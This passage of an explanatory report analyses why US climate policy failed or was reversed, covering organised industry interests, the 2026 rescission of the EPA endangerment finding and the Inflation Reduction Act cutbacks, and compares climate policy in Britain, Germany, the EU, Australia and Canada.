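The spending by winners complicates Olson's account. Waxman–Markey had concentrated benefits as well as concentrated costs, partly because its sponsors included free permits for some industries. In *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, Meng estimated that the law would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion overall, but that industries entitled to free permits did better. Meng and Rode suggest that the losers may have been better at organising or gathering information, though they cannot confirm this with their data. Opponents may also have had an advantage because they only had to stop the bill at one stage, while supporters had to get it through every committee and both chambers.

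Most corporate opponents of climate action were outside the highest-emitting industries, according to *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition* (Cory, Lerner and Osgood, 2021), which collected data on companies' public political activity on the issue. A manufacturer that emits little may still buy large amounts of steel or electricity, or sell its products to oil companies. Climate policy therefore creates more opponents than Olson's example of one threatened industry suggests.

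### Carbon interests in both parties

The political scientist Matto Mildenberger argues in *Carbon Captured* (2020) that these interests are hard to defeat because they have allies on both sides of politics. Companies that depend on fossil fuels usually have influence in the conservative party, while their workers' unions have influence in the party of the left. Mildenberger calls this double representation. Whichever party wins an election, someone inside it will try to protect carbon-intensive industries. Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021) explains another part of the argument, that climate policy also divides businesses and workers among themselves. Miners, for instance, have a stake in a coal mine that teachers do not. These divisions make it hard for supporters of climate action to unite either party behind it.

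The Democratic Party had several such defenders. John Dingell, whose Michigan district depended on car manufacturing, was the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy and spent decades resisting stricter rules for cars. House Democrats replaced Dingell with Waxman as chairman in late 2008, by 137 votes to 122, which opened the way for Waxman–Markey. Waxman still needed the support of Rick Boucher, a Democrat from Virginia's coal country. Boucher obtained generous free permits for coal-burning utilities in return for supporting the bill, but still lost his seat in 2010.

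Double representation explains the 1990s well. The AFL-CIO and the coal companies were on the same side in 1997, and Byrd and Boren were Democrats. It explains less about 2010, when Senate Republicans were united but unions were divided. The United Steelworkers, for example, supported Waxman–Markey after its sponsors added protection for industries that compete with imports.

Carbon-dependent companies also fought climate laws after they had passed. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes, another political scientist, follows state laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio that require utilities to get some of their electricity from renewable sources. She argues that utilities may not resist such a law much when a state adopts it, because nobody can be sure how it will work. She calls this uncertainty the "fog of enactment". Once utilities see what the law costs them, they try to weaken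 it through legislators, regulators, the courts and public campaigns.

Ohio legislators passed a renewable energy law almost unanimously in 2008, then froze it for two years in 2014 after pressure from utilities, including FirstEnergy. In 2019 they sharply cut its targets in a law that also made customers subsidise nuclear and coal plants. Prosecutors later showed that FirstEnergy had funnelled about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, Larry Householder, who went to prison. Arizona's largest utility secretly paid for campaigns to elect its own regulators.

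Stokes studied a few states in detail, so her account cannot be used to estimate how often utilities succeed. California and New York, for example, strengthened their laws over the same period. But her cases do show utilities turning Republican legislators against policies the legislators had once supported.

### Did reformers choose the wrong strategy?

Skocpol offered a different explanation of the 2010 defeat. In 2007 a group of companies and environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to agree on a cap-and-trade plan and persuade Congress to pass it. Its members assumed that business support would win over some Republicans, as it had for the acid rain programme of 1990. According to Skocpol, they negotiated with insiders and paid for national advertising, but did not build organisations of ordinary citizens who could pressure members of Congress back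 home.

They were therefore poorly prepared when activists in the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, filled town hall meetings in the summer of 2009 to denounce the bill. The movement grew to about 900 local groups, and its voters and donors threatened to replace any Republican who compromised. John McCain, who had sponsored the earlier cap-and-trade bills, faced a conservative challenger in the Republican primary and stopped cooperating.

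Skocpol's main evidence is a comparison with health care. Democrats passed a major health reform in March 2010, in the same recession, with the same president and against the same Tea Party. This counts against environmentalists' most common excuses, the economy and Barack Obama's lack of leadership. Health reformers had invested in a coalition of unions and community groups with branches around the country. For the next attempt at a climate law, Skocpol recommended a similar alliance and a simple plan to return most of the money from a carbon tax or permit sales to citizens in annual cheques. The cheques would give people a visible benefit to defend, which is a sensible response to Olson's problem.

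But the comparison with health care is weaker than it looks. All 60 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the Senate health bill, so it needed no Republican votes. A climate bill needed several, because coal-state Democrats would not support it. Skocpol acknowledged this, and wrote that Senate rules and regional divisions made the failure "quite unsurprising" in one respect. It is therefore hard to say how much difference better organising could have made. A critic of Skocpol's report concluded in Time that no strategy, including the annual cheques, could have won 60 votes in 2009.

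Pooley, who had joined the Environmental Defense Fund after writing about the campaign, defended USCAP in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. Pooley said that USCAP was the main reason the bill had passed the House, and that campaigners had always planned to combine it with public pressure but did so badly. They had to move quickly while Democrats controlled Congress, which left no time to build a movement. Pooley also argued that Skocpol underrated the money of the oil companies, which fought the bill in earnest only after the House vote. Because the Fund was a leading member of USCAP, Pooley had an interest in this defence, but the House vote does support it.

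Two other replies soften the charge that the environmentalists were naive. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) noted that most political analysts had not foreseen the Tea Party either. In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, David Roberts agreed with most of Skocpol's diagnosis. But he thought the bill would have passed if the recession had come later or if senators could not have used the filibuster, and that commentators would then have praised USCAP's strategy. That seems too optimistic about the coal-state Democrats. Skocpol is more convincing on why Republicans would not compromise than on what reformers could have done about it.

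### Did party division or organised interests come first?

Organised interests were blocking climate measures before the parties had fully divided over climate change. Boren, who stopped the BTU tax, was a Democrat from an oil state. The 1997 resolution passed without a vote against it, and Republican and Democratic voters still gave the same answers about global warming a year later. As late as 2003, the McCain–Lieberman bill had supporters and opponents in both parties.

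But the parties in Congress were already moving apart on other environmental issues. By Skocpol's calculation, the gap between their average scores from the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), which rates members on their environmental votes, rose from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000. Some of the increase could reflect which votes LCV chose to count, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

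It is harder to establish whether industry caused the Republican shift. A report by the Senate Democrats' Special Committee on the Climate Crisis argues that fossil fuel executives realised they needed to control only one party and chose the Republicans, who relied more on business donations. It cites Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who supported a carbon price and lost a 2010 primary to a challenger with industry funding. This is one party's account of its opponents, and Skocpol attributes the same defeat to Tea Party voters and donors. Inglis had also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout. Roberts thought that ideological billionaires had by then become more powerful among Republicans than business. The best known of these billionaires, Charles and David Koch, owned oil refineries, so the two groups are hard to separate.

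Studies of voting in Congress find that industry money and party both matter. *Another avenue of action* (Ard 2017) found that representatives who received money from industries opposed to climate action were less likely to vote for environmental measures, even after accounting for their districts and for polarization in Congress. *Corporate Capture of Congress in Carbon Politics* (Gao and Huang) examined climate votes in both chambers and, according to *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024), found that members who received large donations from carbon-emitting companies were more likely to cast sceptical votes. But companies give money to politicians who already agree with them, so these results may overstate the effect of donations.

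*Who Governs Climate Change* (2025) offers better evidence because it looks at where companies are located instead of whom they fund. Representatives were less likely to support Waxman–Markey if their districts had more carbon-intensive businesses, and more likely to support it if their districts had more clean-technology businesses. To check that business presence was affecting votes, the researchers also used the shale drilling boom, which changed local economies for reasons largely unrelated to how a representative would vote. Conservative representatives responded more strongly to local businesses than others did, though active public opinion could weaken the effect.

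In the 1990s, organised interests could stop climate measures with help from both parties. By 2010, Republican opposition had become nearly automatic, and senators had political reasons for it beyond the costs to any industry. George Voinovich, a Republican senator from Ohio, told Time, "If Obama was for it, we had to be against it." After Republicans won the House that November, companies had much less reason to lobby against a cap. By Brulle's count, spending on climate lobbying fell from $715.5 million in the 2009–2010 Congress to $153.8 million in the 2015–2016 Congress.

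## Why did the climate policies that the United States adopted not last?

After the cap-and-trade bill failed in 2010, President Barack Obama's administration regulated emissions under an old air pollution law, and in 2022 Democrats in Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy. Republicans undid most of both the regulations and the subsidies within about a year and a half of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. Trump's administration considered disputing climate science to justify ending the regulations, but it relied on legal arguments and left the science aside.

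### Regulating carbon under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that it judges to contribute to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2003 the George W. Bush administration refused to apply this requirement to greenhouse gases. Massachusetts and other states sued, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The Court held that EPA could decline to regulate them only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or if it could reasonably explain why it was unable to decide.

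Obama's EPA issued the endangerment finding in December 2009. The agency concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that new vehicles contribute to this threat. The finding did not itself limit emissions, but it obliged the agency to do so, and the first standards for cars followed in 2010. *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, by Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), describes how the EPA then used the same evidence to justify rules for power plants, aircraft and oil and gas wells.

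The most ambitious of these rules was the Clean Power Plan of 2015. The Act requires EPA to base its limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", which had usually meant equipment or practices at the plant itself. The Clean Power Plan also counted shifting generation from coal to gas, wind and solar, so a coal plant could not meet the limits just by running more efficiently. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 before it took effect. In 2019 the first Trump administration replaced it with a rule that, according to RTO Insider's *EPA Finalizes CPP Replacement*, sought efficiency improvements and ruled out switching fuels.

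In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Obama administration had exceeded its authority. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic and political importance. It did not question the endangerment finding or EPA's power to limit emissions at individual plants. In 2024 the Biden administration therefore issued a narrower rule, which required coal plants and some gas plants to capture much of their CO2.

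American emissions also fell for reasons other than regulation. The Clean Power Plan aimed to cut CO2 from power plants to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. Power companies never had to comply with the plan, but they exceeded that target in 2019, mainly because gas and renewables had become cheaper than coal.

### The legal case for rescinding the finding

On 12 February 2026 EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives three main reasons:

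- **The wording of the Act.** EPA now reads "air pollution" as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, such as smog. CO2 spreads around the world and does its harm by changing the climate.
- **The major questions doctrine.** Regulating greenhouse gases affects the whole economy, and Congress never clearly told EPA to do it.
- **Futility.** The standards cost a great deal and barely change the global temperature.

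The administration's underlying argument is that elected legislators should choose the country's response to climate change, and that Congress did not do so when it wrote a law against domestic air pollution. This has some force, since Congress had considered a cap on emissions and failed to pass it. The administration also says the standards were pushing Americans into electric cars they might not want. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) estimates that the rule will save over $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs, although the rule's legal arguments do not depend on that estimate.

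Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) reply in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the Supreme Court has already rejected much of this. The Bush administration also argued that the Act covered only local pollution and that Congress would not have left so large a decision to an agency. The Court answered that Congress had deliberately used broad language so that the law would not become obsolete as science advanced. Kranz and colleagues add that the Act's definition of "welfare" mentions climate, though EPA says this refers to local weather patterns.

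EPA also warns that under the old reading it might have to regulate even water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas too. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because extra water vapour from exhaust pipes falls as rain within days and so, unlike CO2, hardly adds to warming.

The futility argument relies on climate modelling. EPA estimates that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make the world 0.037°C cooler and the sea level 1.4 centimetres lower in 2100 than they would otherwise be. The standards would achieve perhaps half of that. By comparison, measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

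The conclusion does not follow from these estimates, though they may well be right. In 2009 EPA calculated that vehicles of the kinds it could regulate produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gases. About 23 sources of that size would account for all the world's emissions, and by EPA's reasoning it would be futile to regulate any of them. The Supreme Court considered this problem in 2007 and said that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time. A better argument for the administration is that American cuts achieve little unless other countries also cut emissions, but that is a reason to negotiate with those countries, and the administration was leaving the treaties through which governments do so.

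### What became of the scientific case

EPA had originally planned to challenge the science too. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for disputing mainstream climate science to write a report. They accepted that CO2 warms the planet, but argued that the warming would do less economic damage than commonly believed and that American policy could have only a tiny effect on it. EPA cited the report in August 2025 when it first proposed to rescind the endangerment finding. In a letter supporting the proposal, Kentucky and other states said that the science had not justified the finding in 2009 and that the scientific case for it had since weakened (Kentucky Attorney General, 2025).

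More than 85 scientists quickly responded with a critique of over 400 pages. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a separate review of the evidence. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that the evidence for it had become stronger, and that the harm from human-caused greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

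The report also faced a legal challenge. American law requires outside advisory groups to be balanced and to work in the open. A federal court ruled in January 2026 that the Energy Department had broken these requirements, according to a timeline from Harvard EELP, a law school programme. Two weeks later, EPA said in a footnote to the final rule that it was not relying on the report for any part of its decision because of concerns that commenters had raised.

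EPA did not accept the 2009 science either. In the rule, EPA wrote that its head, Lee Zeldin, still has concerns about the science but that the agency has no authority to settle the matter. Legal experts told Tandon and colleagues that EPA dropped the scientific argument with the coming court cases in mind. That is plausible, because judges would probably have found it easier to reject a finding that contradicted the National Academies than to reject a new reading of a statute.

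*The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, contends that several of the rule's "statutory" arguments depend on disputing basic climate science. This is partly right. The rule describes the link between emissions and harm as too uncertain and remote for the Act to cover, which is hard to separate from a claim about evidence. But the futility argument uses standard climate models, and the argument about local pollution would be the same however dangerous climate change was. A judge could therefore accept all of the IPCC's findings and still uphold the rescission.

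### The lawsuits

Health and environmental groups sued on the day the rule was officially published. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) lists the other challengers, including a group of young people, a union, a trade association for electric vehicles, and Massachusetts with two dozen other states and territories. Twenty-five states, led by West Virginia and Kentucky, asked to help defend the rule.

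On 5 October 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the rule while the case continues. It also refused to delay the case so that EPA could first consider complaints that the public had no chance to comment on the new modelling. The Climate Litigation Database records that the court gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments, so it had not yet considered whether the rescission is lawful.

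The case will probably end at the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices in the 2007 majority still serves. Harvard EELP notes that if the courts uphold the rule on the grounds that the Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, future administrations could not use the Act to regulate them either, and only Congress could restore that authority. If the courts uphold the rule only because the standards achieve too little, a later administration could try again with different evidence.

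EPA has begun to extend the argument to power plants. On 14 September 2026 it repealed the Biden administration's carbon limits for them and proposed to rescind all remaining greenhouse gas rules for the industry, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. By early October, states, cities and health groups had challenged the repeal in court (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*).

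The rescission may also weaken the oil companies' defense against climate lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked certain federal lawsuits over emissions because Congress had left the matter to EPA. Boulder, Colorado, is now suing oil companies for climate damages in state court, and the Justice Department has sided with the companies, arguing in part that EPA is the country's primary regulator of greenhouse gases. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, pointed out that this argument is hard to reconcile with EPA's claim that it has no such role. The department can still argue that the Constitution reserves interstate and international matters to the federal government.

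### Subsidies that were supposed to protect themselves

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 avoided these legal problems because Congress passed it. It offered tax credits for wind and solar farms, nuclear plants, batteries, electric cars, carbon capture and American factories that make clean-energy equipment. Democrats passed it through budget reconciliation, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

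Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 expected it to last. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Jonas Meckling and colleagues, 2015) had argued that governments should begin by supporting green industries, because those industries then lobby for stronger policy. Mancur Olson had explained why small groups with much at stake organize more effectively than the wider public. This usually helps opponents of climate policy, who bear concentrated costs, but subsidies concentrate benefits on companies that will defend the policy. The law also paid extra for projects in areas that had depended on fossil fuels. Companies announced battery and solar factories across Georgia, Tennessee and the Carolinas, and Republican districts received well over half of the new investment. Supporters thought the representatives of those districts would not vote to repeal subsidies that kept local factories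 open.

The theory had some early support. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy tax credits. But Trump had promised to end what he called the "green new scam", and Republican leaders needed money to extend the 2017 tax cuts. Cutting the credits would save roughly $500 billion over ten years. That July, all but two House Republicans voted for a tax law that repealed or shortened many of the credits.

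| Tax credit | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended in September 2025 |
| Home insulation, heat pumps and rooftop solar bought by households | Ended in December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Kept into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and made more generous for some uses |
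| Clean-energy factories | Mostly kept, but ended early for wind equipment |

Local interests did have an effect. An earlier House version gave wind and solar developers 60 days to begin construction, and senators extended this to a year. The credits that survived best were for technologies with support in both parties. Oil companies use carbon capture, for example, and many Republicans have long favoured nuclear power. Beneficiaries defended the law, as the theory predicted, but members of Congress were willing to risk less for them than it assumed. A Republican who voted no would have opposed both the party's tax cuts and Trump.

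Few voters would have noticed the loss either. In a Washington Post and University of Maryland poll a year after the law passed, 71% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it.

Princeton University's REPEAT Project estimated that the 2025 law would raise American emissions by about 470 million tonnes a year by 2035, compared with keeping the earlier policies. That is about 7% of the country's 2005 emissions. In 2024, the research firm Rhodium Group expected emissions in 2035 to be 38–56% below the 2005 level. A year later, according to Tandon and colleagues, it expected a fall of 32–44% if the climate regulations stayed and 26–35% if EPA removed them. On these figures, losing the regulations would raise emissions about as much as everything else that changed that year, including the tax law. Emissions still fall in all of Rhodium's projections, because solar and wind power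 can often compete without subsidies.

### Leaving the climate treaty

In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC. The White House said many of them promoted radical climate policies and conflicted with American sovereignty and economic strength. Withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect a year after formal notice, so the country cannot leave before January 2027. The IPCC is not a treaty, so the government can simply stop taking part. American scientists can still work on its reports if an observer organisation nominates them.

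A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the UNFCCC in 1992, and the Senate approved it without recorded opposition. Lawyers disagree about whether a president acting alone can withdraw from such a treaty. The Constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. When senators sued over President Jimmy Carter's withdrawal from a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling the question.

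They also disagree about how a future president could rejoin the UNFCCC. Some argue that the Senate's 1992 approval is still valid, so a president could rejoin at once. Others think it would take a new vote with 67 senators in favour, which is far out of reach while the parties are so divided. Only members of the UNFCCC can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a president who could not rejoin the UNFCCC could not rejoin the agreement either.

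### Reversal at each change of power

| President | Power plants | Vehicles | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009–2017 | Clean Power Plan | First greenhouse gas standards | Joined |
| Trump, 2017–2021 | Replaced the plan with a weaker rule | Weakened the standards | Left |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | New carbon limits | Tightened the standards | Rejoined |
| Trump, since 2025 | Repealed the limits | Repealed all the standards | Left |

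Each of these reversals followed an election that put the other party in the White House, not a change in the science. The White House has changed parties in six of the nine presidential elections since 1992. A company that builds a power plant can expect seven or eight elections during the plant's 30-year life. It has little reason to spend heavily on meeting a carbon limit that the next president may remove, and good reason to delay it in court until then. Policies that change this often therefore achieve less even while they are in force.

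A law passed by only one party can last. The health reform of 2010 also passed without a Republican vote, and when a Republican president and Congress tried to repeal it in 2017, it survived by a single vote in the Senate. By then about 20 million people had gained health insurance through it and could see what they would lose. By contrast, when Congress cut back the Inflation Reduction Act, the law had been in force for less than three years, many of the factories it supported were unfinished, and most of its money went to companies.

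## Did other democracies act sooner on the same science?

Some did. Britain, Germany, Australia and Canada had the same IPCC reports as the United States, and all four put a legal limit or a price on CO2 emissions, which Congress never did. The British and German policies are still in force. Australia repealed its carbon price after two years, and Canada ended its charge on consumers after six.

| Country | Main policy | Vote | Outcome | Emissions, 1990–2023 |
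|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Climate Change Act, 2008 | 463–3 | In force, but the Conservatives promise to repeal it | Down by about half |
| Germany | Renewable Energy Sources Act, 2000 | Social Democrats and Greens outvoted most of the opposition | In force, with many changes | Down by nearly half |
| Australia | Carbon price, 2012 | 74–72 and 36–32 | Repealed in 2014 | Up by about a fifth |
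| Canada | Consumer carbon charge, 2019 | Passed by a Liberal majority | Ended in 2025 | Up by about a seventh |
| United States | Cap on emissions, 2009 | 219–212 in the House | No vote in the Senate | Down by about 5% |

These emissions figures leave out forests and other land use. They also make Australia and Canada look somewhat worse than they are, because both populations grew by over 40% in that time. Emissions per person fell in all five countries.

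### Britain's cross-party law

Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) describes how campaigners and the Conservative opposition pushed Britain's Labour government into a climate law it did not want. Two campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth drafted a bill in 2005, and 412 members of parliament came to support the campaign. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December, wanted to improve his party's image after an election defeat and published his own climate bill. According to a former aide, Labour's environment secretary, David Miliband, said that Labour could not be the only major party against such a bill. The government announced a climate bill in November 2006.

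The House of Commons passed the Climate Change Bill on 28 October 2008 by 463 votes to 3, according to Power Magazine's *UK ministers OK legally binding targets in climate change bill* (2008). Carbon Brief counts 131 Conservatives among the supporters. That number may overstate the party's enthusiasm, since the Labour MP Colin Challen complained in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill* (2008) that far fewer than a third of Conservatives had voted for it at an earlier stage.

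The Act set a binding target for 2050, originally an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels and since 2019 a cut to net zero. To reach it, the government must set five-year limits on total emissions, called carbon budgets, 12 years in advance. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond to the committee but can reject its advice, although Cameron had wanted it to set the targets itself. Ministers must also publish policies capable of meeting the budgets. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans did not satisfy the Act.

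Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) put emissions in 2025 at 407 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, 50% below 1990. Almost half of the cut since 2008 came from electricity generation, which no longer uses coal. But the country is not on course for its 2030 target of a 68% cut, and credible plans cover only 44% of the reductions it still needs.

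The Act did not cause the whole decline. Emissions had already fallen by about a fifth by 2008, largely because power companies had switched from coal to gas in the 1990s, and the financial crisis made the first budget easy to meet. Some of the fall also came from Britain importing goods it used to make. *The UK is already showing climate leadership*, from the campaign group National Emergency Briefing, puts the cut at around 20% once imports, aviation and shipping are included.

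Britain also faced fewer obstacles to climate action than the United States. Carbon interests had influence in both major American parties, which hampered the Democrats. They had much less influence in Labour, because Britain had only a few thousand coal miners left by 2008.

The cross-party consensus ended on 2 October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) blames the Act for high energy bills and the loss of industry, and proposes a strategy that prioritises cheap energy. Carbon Brief objected that the Act does not tell ministers which policies to adopt and that expensive gas was the main reason for high bills. The first objection is only partly convincing, because a target that courts enforce limits ministers' choices. The former Conservative prime minister Theresa May called the promise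 a "catastrophic mistake", according to Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash*.

In June 2026 the Commons approved a carbon budget that requires an 87% cut in emissions by around 2040. The vote was 329–93, and TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that all 85 Conservatives who took part voted against it. The day before, the House of Lords had voted 61–60 for a motion expressing regret about the budget (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026), but the motion did not block it. Badenoch still says that climate change is real, so the two parties' leaders disagreed about the policy but not the science.

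### Germany and the European Union

Germany began with subsidies. A 1990 law, passed under the conservative chancellor Helmut Kohl, made utilities buy renewable electricity at a set price. In 2000 Social Democrats and Greens replaced it with a more generous law, over the opposition of most Christian Democrats. Anyone who built a wind turbine or installed solar panels now received a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, high enough to cover the technology's cost. All electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge on their bills.

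This arrangement reversed Mancur Olson's problem, because the benefits went to identifiable owners and the costs were spread thinly. Many of the owners were farmers, homeowners and local cooperatives, some of them in conservative regions. When the Christian Democrats returned to power in 2005, they kept the law, though they later sharply cut payments for new solar panels. Renewables supplied about 6% of Germany's electricity in 2000 and now supply more than half. The policy was expensive, and by 2017 the surcharge made up over a fifth of a household's electricity price. The government moved the cost to the federal budget in 2022.

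Germany was much slower to give up coal, which had defenders in both main parties. Parliament did not set an end date until July 2020, when it voted 314–237 to close the last coal plants by 2038 and promised about €40 billion to mining regions. The country closed its last nuclear plants in 2023, while it was still burning coal. German emissions in 2024 were 48% below 1990 levels, but part of that drop came from the collapse of East German industry after reunification.

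The European Union (EU) tried to introduce a carbon tax in 1992 and failed, because tax measures need the consent of every member government. Emissions trading counted as environmental policy, which needed the support of only a large majority of governments. The EU's emissions market opened in January 2005 for power stations and heavy industry. Under this cap-and-trade scheme, each company must hand in one permit for every tonne of CO2 it emits. Permits have value only if there are fewer of them than the tonnes of CO2 companies would otherwise emit.

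At first it was not. Governments gave away nearly all the permits, relying heavily on companies' own forecasts, and each had reason to be generous to its own industry. In spring 2006 the first measured emissions figures showed that companies had received about 4% more permits for 2005 than they needed. The price, then around €30, halved within weeks. It fell almost to zero in 2007, because companies could not use those permits in the next trading period. The recession that followed left a surplus of about two billion permits, more than a year's worth, and by 2013 the price was below €5.

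The EU then held back permits and later cancelled many of them. In early 2023 the price briefly passed €100, and by 2024 emissions from the power stations and factories in the scheme had fallen to about half their 2005 level. The market took well over a decade to work properly. It had that time because repealing it would have required a majority in the European Parliament and most of the member governments, whereas a new American president can start undoing regulations at once.

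### Australia and Canada

Both major Australian parties promised emissions trading at the 2007 election. But the Liberals, the main conservative party, split over the Labor government's bill. In December 2009 they voted 42 to 41 to replace their leader, Malcolm Turnbull, who supported the bill, with Tony Abbott, who opposed it. The Senate rejected the bill the next day. The Greens also voted against it because they considered it too weak.

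Labor's next prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax, then lost her majority and needed the Greens to govern. Parliament passed a carbon price in late 2011, by 74–72 in the House and 36–32 in the Senate. From July 2012 large emitters paid A$23 a tonne. Abbott campaigned to "axe the tax" and won the 2013 election. The Senate voted 39–32 to repeal it on 17 July 2014. Emissions from the main electricity grid fell while the price applied and rose in the year after it ended, though falling demand and unusually high hydroelectric output also contributed to the fall.

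Official figures put Australia's emissions in 2025 about 28% below 2005. Most of that comes from landowners clearing less forest.

Canada's Liberals tried to make their carbon price popular by returning about 90% of the money to households, much as Theda Skocpol had recommended for the United States. Parliament passed the policy in 2018, and from April 2019 it added a charge of C$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide to fuel in provinces without a similar policy. The charge had risen to C$80 by 2024. Canada's parliamentary budget office calculated that most families received more than they paid in direct costs.

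The rebates did not save the policy. They were deposited in bank accounts, often under an obscure label, and many Canadians did not realise they were getting them, but everyone saw the price of petrol. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, borrowed Abbott's slogan. Mark Carney, who became Liberal prime minister in March 2025, set the charge to zero from 1 April and won an election four weeks later. Carney had been the UN's envoy for climate finance, so doubt about the science cannot explain the decision. Large industrial emitters still pay a carbon price. Canada's emissions in 2023 were 8.5% below their 2005 level, and the oil and gas industry produced about 30% of them.

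The right can support a carbon tax while the left opposes it. In British Columbia, a centre-right government introduced one in 2008, and the left-wing opposition campaigned against it at the next election.

### Do conservatives doubt the science everywhere?

In spring 2016, psychologists asked 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories about their politics and whether they thought humans were causing climate change. They measured the correlation between right-wing politics and doubt. A correlation of 0 means that a person's politics does not help predict their answer, and 1 means that it predicts the answer perfectly.

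| Country | Correlation between right-wing politics and doubt |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 |
| Australia | 0.30 |
| Canada | 0.16 |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 |
| Germany | −0.04 |

Squaring the correlations shows that people's politics accounted for 19% of the variation in climate doubt in the United States and less than 1% in Britain. The researchers also used four other measures of people's outlook, such as individualism and belief in conspiracy theories. The United States was the only country where all five measures were reliably linked to doubt. In the other countries, about three quarters of the correlations were not reliable. Removing inattentive respondents left only about 160 people per country, so each correlation could be off by around 0.15. That is precise enough to show that the United States was unusual, but not to show that British conservatives were no more doubtful than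 anyone else.

More recent surveys find political divisions in more countries. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology* analysed answers from 10,641 people in 26 countries. Columbia University's *Global study finds trust in climate scientists split across political spectrum* reports that people on the right trusted these scientists less in 22 of the 26 countries. People on the left trusted them less in China and Indonesia, and trust did not differ by politics in Egypt and Georgia. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in 15 countries people on the left were much more likely than people on the right to call climate change a major threat. These questions don't measure whether people accept that humans cause warming, since someone can accept that and still distrust climate scientists or worry little.

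However, left and right in Germany moved apart on climate change between 2016 and 2022, according to *Growing Polarisation* (Coffé, Crawley and Givens, 2026), which used repeated interviews with the same Germans.

Politicians are more divided than voters on climate change. A study of 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight countries, including Australia, Germany and Norway, found that right-wing politicians were more sceptical about human-caused warming than right-wing voters. The University of Konstanz's *Political representatives more polarized on climate change than their constituents* (2026) suggests that this gap can make climate policy harder to carry out. The gap is also what one would expect if voters take cues from party leaders, though a single survey cannot show who influenced whom.

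### Fossil fuels and electoral systems

In the 2016 survey, right-wing politics was more strongly associated with doubt in countries with higher emissions per person. The University Network's *New Study Uncovers Political Divide in Trust Towards Climate Scientists* reports that political divisions over trust in climate scientists were also widest in democracies with high emissions. One likely reason is that such countries have larger industries with a motive to spread doubt, and more people whose jobs or habits would have to change. But a comparison of 25 countries cannot rule out other explanations.

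A country that depends on fossil fuels can still act on climate change at home. Norway, a major oil exporter, has taxed CO2 since 1991. The tax threatened fewer people than it would have in Australia, because Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower. Norway also went on producing oil and gas for export.

Electoral systems may matter too. Under proportional representation, a party's share of seats roughly matches its share of votes, so a small green party can join a government. The German Greens did so in 1998 with under 7% of the vote, and two years later helped pass the renewable energy law. In countries where each district elects one member, a few angry voters in closely fought districts can decide who governs, which makes a visible carbon price risky. This explanation fits Canada and Australia's lower house, but not Britain, which elects MPs the same way as Canada and still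 passed one of the world's first comprehensive climate laws. Support from both main parties there apparently made up for the electoral system.

### Free-riding between countries

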